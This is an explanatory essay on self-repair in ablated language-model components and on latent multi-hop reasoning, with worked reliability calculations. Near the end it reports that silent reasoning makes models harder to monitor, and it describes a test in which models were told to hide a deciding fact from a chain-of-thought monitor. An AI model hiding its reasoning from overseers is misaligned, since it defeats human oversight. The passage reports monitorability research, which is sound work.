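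Other signs of redundancy also don't show whether the components fail on the same inputs. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found that how much a head attends to a relevant word doesn't necessarily track the model's performance, and they suggest that several heads have overlapping functions. Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits in a copying task, which also suggests redundancy. A more direct test would measure each component's contribution to the logit difference on many prompts and check which contributions turn negative on the same prompts.

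### Early studies of self-repair

Researchers have more evidence about components they remove deliberately. Later components often make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. The best-known example is the backup heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which Gong, Lu and colleagues remeasured in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three Name Mover heads reduced the average margin of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

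Self-repair also occurs in larger models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on another prompt, then measured each later layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. In some cases, a later attention layer's effect grew. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Repair was strongest for middle layers, where these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

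Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues found this surprising, since components are never ablated in normal use and the spare capacity seems wasteful. They speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can compensate.

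*Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguished two kinds of self-repair in the IOI circuit. Two negative heads attend to the name that the Name Movers promote and lower its logit. When the Name Movers are removed, these heads suppress the name less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the Name Movers are promoting, so removing the Name Movers makes them attend to it more and raise its logit.

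Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then tested individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

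Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly. For the same head, the rest of the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's original contribution on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of it.

One cause is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division shrinks everything else less. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and no later component responds, then

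$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as only a rough indication. The rescaling also does little for reliability, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor and so can't by itself raise the right answer's logit back above a wrong one's.

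Another cause is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, so that together they add $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the experimenter measures $0.7x$ of self-repair. A few neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair, but they varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

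### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that anti-erasure explains most self-repair. The researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of its preference for the right answer.

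Earlier studies had removed components completely, so they could not distinguish a backup that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the core's signal gradually. They set its strength $\lambda$ to 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint between the true and false versions, and −1 for the value from the opposite version. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

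$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the unaltered model, 0.5 when the core is neutral and 1.5 when the core's signal is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

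Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components. They also studied only one task in detail, though in a smaller test on the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights.

This account is partly compatible with the idea of backup heads. Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the Name Movers made the backups respond more, as expected if the response is proportional. The backups also contributed 0.57 logits before any removal, so as a group they were already active.

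### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether self-repair depends on a model's size. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in IOI prompts and accounted for the result with

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution lost and $H$ is the fall in the correct name's margin. $R$ is the effect of weaker suppression, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

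They then removed similar amounts of direct contribution from six Pythia models, which had the same training data in the same order. The last column is the repair, $D - H$, as a share of $D$:

| Model | Contribution lost (logits) | Fall in margin (logits) | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
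| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest restored only about a third of it. One reason is that the larger models had less suppression to release. The suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B. Pythia-12B's backup heads still help, since the margin fell by another 0.30 logits when the main ones were prevented from responding. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may change in the opposite direction and cancel much of the benefit.

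These results cover one task with fixed sentence patterns, so they don't rule out strong repair elsewhere in large models. McGrath and colleagues found 70% repair in a seven-billion-parameter model, though they removed whole layers and used factual questions. Still, the near-complete repair in GPT-2 small is a poor guide to how well a much larger model will perform after the same kind of damage.

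### Removed components and natural errors

When an experimenter removes a component, the earlier parts of the model still work normally, so any backup receives the right information. But a natural error may begin in an earlier layer and affect both the component and its backup.

Suppose a main module and its backup rely on the same earlier signal, which is wrong in 15% of contexts. Both modules fail when the signal is wrong. When it is right, each works 94.1% of the time, independently of the other. Each module's overall reliability is then 0.85 × 0.941, or 80%.

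If an experimenter removes the main module in contexts where it was working, the backup succeeds 94.1% of the time, which looks like excellent redundancy. But most of the main module's natural failures come from the shared signal. The share of those failures in which the backup still works is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.059 \times 0.941}{0.20} \approx 0.24$$

The backup therefore compensates for only about 24% of natural failures. The pair works in 84.7% of contexts, much closer to the 80% expected if both components always failed together than to the 96% expected if they failed independently.

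The Name Mover heads in the IOI circuit and their backups may share errors. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the backup heads' input with the residual stream that the Name Movers read, the backups also began to copy the name. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal. If that signal pointed to the wrong name, both would probably copy it.

A component that fails naturally may also write a wrong value instead of nothing. A backup that responds only to a missing output would then stay inactive. Some forms of self-repair could still help. A head that suppresses whichever name the model is promoting should also weaken a wrong name, and the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues studied opposed the core even when the researchers reversed its signal. But the researchers changed only the core in that experiment, so the rest of the model still processed the original statement.

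Gupta and colleagues came somewhat closer to natural damage by reducing the precision of the heads' weights, as developers do to save memory. The heads remained active but worked less well. In Pythia-410M, 55% of the loss in their contribution reached the output, compared with 91% in Pythia-12B. But the researchers damaged only the chosen heads, so this experiment also left the earlier signals intact.

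Damaged text is a better test of shared failure because it affects every component that reads it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) gave five language models questions in which they had deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. They describe recovery from such damage as related to self-repair but distinct from it. The models often still answered correctly, but accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Garg and Beck left the answer options untouched, and when a passage contained the answer, they damaged only the words around it, so part of the recovery may have come from clues that remained in the text.

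A linear probe on the first layer's activity predicted which damaged prompts would lead to a wrong answer, with an average AUROC of 0.78. Many of these failures were therefore partly predictable before most of the model's components had processed the prompt. This is consistent with a common cause, although the probe may have detected questions that were difficult even without the damage.

### How repair distorts estimates of importance

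Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose a head supplies 2 logits and a backup supplies 1.8 logits only when that head is missing. Removing the head lowers the total by 0.2 logits, removing the backup changes nothing, and removing both lowers the total by 2. Tests of one component at a time would miss most of what this pair does. In GPT-2 small, removing the Name Movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

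Gong and colleagues search for hidden backups by measuring how much a component's importance grows after they remove a set of main components $S$:

$$g(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $E$ is how much the model's output changes when they also remove component $u$. In the example, the backup scores 1.8 − 0 = 1.8. A component that never matters scores zero. On the IOI circuit, this score distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

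The method was less informative about other mechanisms. Across twelve further tests, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair that each component actually contributed. The method also requires the researcher to already know the main components.

The choice of replacement value can distort a neuron's measured importance in either direction. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false version, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past the value for "false", to $\lambda = -2$ on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, instead of removing its information. On the true statement, this pushes the model towards the wrong answer and exaggerates the neuron's importance. On the false statement, it strengthens the right answer and can make the neuron look harmful.

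Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed, which keeps the model closer to its usual activity. They also note that partial repair is often a minor problem when researchers only need to decide which components belong in a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when ablation underestimates their importance. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified, especially if the model repairs some of them much more than others.

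## Components in sequence: when one module depends on another

A model usually has to find the country where someone was born before it can name that country's capital. The module that looks up the capital depends on the one that finds the country, so a failure in either can make the answer wrong. Adding a step that has to succeed usually makes an answer less reliable, unlike adding a backup, which makes it more reliable.

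### Why average reliabilities don't simply multiply

Suppose a chain of two modules gives the right answer only if both work, and each works in 80% of contexts. If they fail in exactly the same contexts, the chain works in 80%. If their failures are independent, it works in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If their failures never overlap, one or the other fails in 40% of contexts, so the chain works in 60%. Shared failures therefore help a chain, because two failures in the same context cause only one wrong answer, although they make a backup less useful.

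The correct expression for any number of steps is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i-1 \text{ right})$$

Multiplying the modules' average reliabilities gives the reliability of the whole chain if their failures are independent. If they are not, the product can be far off in a long chain. When 100 modules each work in 99% of contexts, the chain works in 99% of contexts if all the failures coincide, 37% if they are independent, and none if every module fails in a different 1%.

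Each conditional probability must also be measured on the inputs that the earlier modules produce. Suppose the first step is right 90% of the time, and the second is right 95% of the time on clean test inputs but only 70% of the time on the first step's actual correct outputs. The chain then succeeds 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time, not 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The second module might fail on a correct output because the signal is weak, appears in a late layer, or lies along a slightly different direction from the clean one.

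A wrong intermediate value can still lead to a right answer. If a model believes that someone born in France was born in Germany, it will name the wrong capital but the right currency. Let $r$ be the first step's reliability, $q_1$ the chance of a right answer when that step is right, and $q_0$ the chance when it is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{right answer}) = r\,q_1 + (1-r)\,q_0$$

With $r = 0.9$, $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_0 = 0.3$, the model answers correctly 66% of the time, although both steps work together only 63% of the time.

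### Looking for two steps inside a model

Researchers have studied chains mostly through questions that combine two facts, which the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. If a question asks for the capital of the country where someone was born, the country is the linking item, which they call the bridge entity. They expected a circuit in which early layers find the country and add it to the residual stream at the end of the words that describe it. Attention heads then copy this information to the last position, where later layers look up the capital. But a model could also answer from memory or guess a popular answer without finding the country.

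In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each step separately in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. To test the first step, identifying the singer, they changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'", for example, in a question about the singer's mother, and checked whether the activity at the end of the phrase gave more probability to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". To test the second step, using the name to answer the question, they pushed that activity slightly to favour the name. If the model uses the name, its answer should become more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

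The first test succeeded in about 70% of cases, the second in about 60%, and both in about 40%. Random changes would pass each test half of the time and both a quarter of the time, so the average evidence for a working chain was modest. The evidence varied greatly by type of question. For one type about national anthems, both tests succeeded in 66% to 82% of cases. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests in more than 64% of cases. This threshold is the square of 80%, the standard for each step alone, though the paper's abstract gives the threshold itself as 80%.

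Larger models were better only at the first step. The best result for that step rose from 71% at 7 billion parameters to 78% at 70 billion, while the best result for the second step fell from 64% to 61%.

### A first step that finishes too late

The order of the layers can break such a chain. If a model finds the country in layer 20, after the layers that hold its capital, it can no longer look up the capital. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six Llama and Pythia models for this problem with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They discarded questions a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it answered correctly about each fact separately.

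To read an entity from the model's activity, they copied the activity into a second prompt that led the model to describe whatever the activity represented. John Lennon usually became readable at the end of "Imagine" in early layers, and Yoko Ono at the last position in later ones. They also blocked attention between the two positions and used other tests to find when information moved from one to the other. These are the average layers for Llama 3 8B, which has 32:

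| Stage | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity first readable | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information first moves to the last position | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Correct answer first readable at the last position | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In the failures, the information tended to move before the model had found the bridge entity. This is consistent with the steps running out of order, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

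The correct answer was also readable at the last position in 33% to 65% of the failures. In some of these cases, the model may have computed the answer but not used it. The method may also have completed the lookup itself, since the copied activity passes through more layers in the second prompt.

### Feeding later activity back to earlier layers

If the first step finishes too late, running its result through earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, in which they recorded the activity at one position in a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted that activity at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, activity from layer 20 might replace the activity in layer 8, so that every layer from 9 onwards processes the later result.

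Depending on the model and position, this corrected 32% to 66% of the failures. But a failure counted as corrected if any combination of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 combinations, so some successes could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of them, because in Llama 2 13B the successes at the last position clustered where activity from upper layers went into lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

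Biran and colleagues don't consider back-patching a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. They expect written reasoning to work much better.

### Facts that a model learned separately

Layer order doesn't explain every failure. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Because the facts were invented, no model could have memorised the combined answer from earlier training. The training also included two-step questions about other invented people, answered both with and without written reasoning.

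The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps, but when they didn't, their accuracy was no better than chance. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would have the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, so layer order alone should have left accuracy near 50%. Accuracy also stayed near chance when the researchers forced Llama 3 8B to learn the facts in that layer order.

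The same model did better when only the first fact was invented. For example, after learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, it had to name the language's real creator. It was over 99% accurate on the invented facts and about 65% accurate on the real ones. Multiplying these figures gives an expected accuracy of about 64% on the combined questions, but the model got only about 20% right.

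Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model has to use the bridge entity in two ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use "Hay" as an input. The network's internal representation of "Hay" as an output may not work as an input. This remains a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

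The models could also combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. Seeing the facts together in training might let a model link the first item directly to the answer, and facts in the prompt don't have to be retrieved from its weights. Questions about real facts can therefore make a chain look more reliable than it is. Balesni and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues found a true two-step circuit working alongside a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

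### How well newer models do

Newer models are much better at chaining facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions that combine real facts unlikely to appear together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
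|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four steps, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong. Although unlikely, some hidden reasoning may still have raised its scores.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 written after the question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The filler gives the model more positions to work at in parallel, which may let it search for the same fact in several ways. It can't add layers to the chain, because a layer can still read only what earlier layers have written.

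By late 2026, silent reasoning had improved far beyond combining two facts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that this makes models harder to oversee. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

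Better pretraining helps models reason without writing out their steps. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models do this better when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also helped.

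One such change, the looped transformer, resembles back-patching. It runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so activity from late layers returns to early ones by design. A fact found late in one pass can then be used in the next. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). If so, its results are not directly comparable with those of older models, which run each layer only once per token.

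### What writing a step down changes

When a model writes "John Lennon" before naming the spouse, the name becomes part of the text. It enters at the first layer and passes through every layer, so it can't arrive too late for the model to recall the second fact. It also arrives in the form that the model learned to use as an input, which would solve the problem of the two roles. The second module then receives an input close to the clean ones researchers test it on.

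Writing out an intermediate answer also turns a graded signal into a definite choice. If the model's activity favours Lennon only slightly over another singer, the written name doesn't show how narrow the margin was. This protects later steps from small errors, but a wrong name looks as definite as a right one, and the earlier uncertainty may be harder to recover.

These benefits depend on whether the later steps use what the model wrote. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this partly by telling models to hide a fact that decided the answer. A monitor then checked whether the written reasoning stated the fact and used it. When the small model Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran its layers eight times instead of four, its score on this test fell from 77.9% to 41.8% for logic problems. Other tasks showed smaller or different changes, and looped models did not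 score much worse overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Still, when a model doesn't use a sentence it wrote, checking that sentence gives little evidence about whether the answer is correct.

### How errors grow with the number of steps

If every step succeeded independently at the same rate $p$, a chain of $n$ steps would succeed with probability $p^n$. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two silent steps would put $p$ at about 0.77, which predicts 46% on three steps and 36% on four. It actually scored 34% on three and near chance on four, so accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate predicts. Running out of layers could cause this, but the longer questions also used different facts, which may have been harder.

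Greenblatt also compared questions that differ by roughly one step. Claude Opus 4.5 could silently add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, with 85.7% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Naming an element should be easy for these models when the question gives its atomic number, so the last step seems to fail mainly because the model has to compute that number silently.

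Whether each fact depends on the last matters more than the number of facts. Models were better at adding several separate facts than at following a chain of the same length. They also followed chains much better when the prompt supplied the facts. Opus 4.5 was perfect on two and three steps and over 75% accurate on four when the prompt included a table for each step and repeated the problem several times.

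Written reasoning can contain far more steps, so even rare errors matter. Zhao and colleagues found that 0.2% of the steps in their logic task were wrong. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, a 100-step solution would be error-free 82% of the time, and a 1,000-step solution 14% of the time.

An error in the text need not be final, because the model can notice it and go back. Suppose a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a wrong one recovers with probability $c$. The chance that it is on the right track after $n$ steps is

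$$a_n = \frac{c}{e+c} + \frac{e}{e+c}\,(1-e-c)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and no recovery, 37% of solutions are on the right track after 100 steps, and almost none after 1,000. With $c = 0.09$, the share levels off at 90%. A modest ability to correct mistakes can therefore matter more than making each step slightly more accurate.

The formula assumes that the model can recover from every error. If it can never detect one in five of its errors, each step has a 0.2% chance of introducing an undetectable one, and only 14% of 1,000-step solutions will avoid them. Recovery is easier when something outside the model exposes the mistake, such as a program that fails to run, but a false belief about where someone was born may go undetected however many times the same model checks it.

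### Which module to improve

To decide which module to improve, a developer can ask how much the whole chain gains from a small improvement in each one. This is the derivative of the chain's reliability $R$ with respect to that module's reliability $r_i$:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{R}{r_i}$$

Here each $r_i$ is the conditional reliability on real inputs. In the chain with reliabilities of 90% and 70%, raising the first step's reliability by one percentage point adds 0.7 points to the chain's reliability, while raising the second's by one point adds 0.9. The derivative is always largest for the least reliable step. If the second step's reliability had been taken as 95%, its value on clean test inputs, the first step would have looked like the better one to improve.

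Improving a module helps the system less when the system can tolerate that module's failures. If a wrong intermediate value still gives the right answer 30% of the time, improving the first step by one point adds $q_1 - q_0 = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points instead of 0.7. If the second step has an independent backup that works 80% of the time, improving the main module by one point adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points.

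The best target also changes with context. Suppose a model has these reliabilities on questions about where people were born:

| People in the questions | First step | Second step | Gain per point in first step | Gain per point in second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 98% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Obscure | 40% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Improving the second step helps more with questions about famous people, while improving the first helps more with questions about obscure people. The first step may also depend on whether the model recognises the name at all. If 80% of the questions are about famous people, making the first step one percentage point more accurate for both groups raises average accuracy by 0.74 points, and doing the same for the second step raises it by 0.86. If only 20% are about famous people, the gains are 0.86 points for the first step and 0.52 for the second. A developer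 who measured the modules on one mix of questions could therefore choose the wrong module to improve for a different mix.

Some modules are harder to improve than others, so it also helps to know how much a perfect version of each would add. In the chain whose steps are 90% and 70% reliable, perfecting the first step would add 7 points and perfecting the second would add 27. Researchers can estimate this gain by supplying the correct intermediate value. When Wen and colleagues did this for long additions, supplying the true carry helped much more than supplying the true column sum.

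Back-patching gives a rougher indication for two-step questions. In Llama 3 8B, back-patching at the last position, where the second step happens, corrected 47% of failures, and back-patching at the end of the description, where the first step happens, corrected 39%. In Pythia 6.9B, the figures were 56% and 66% respectively. The step that most needs help may therefore differ between models, even for the same kind of question.

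These calculations assume that improving one module doesn't change the conditional reliability of the others. But the extra cases that a better first step gets right are likely to be hard ones, such as obscure people born in small countries, and the second step may do worse on them. If it is right on only 40% of these cases instead of its usual 70%, each percentage point gained in the first step adds 0.4 points to the accuracy of the whole chain.
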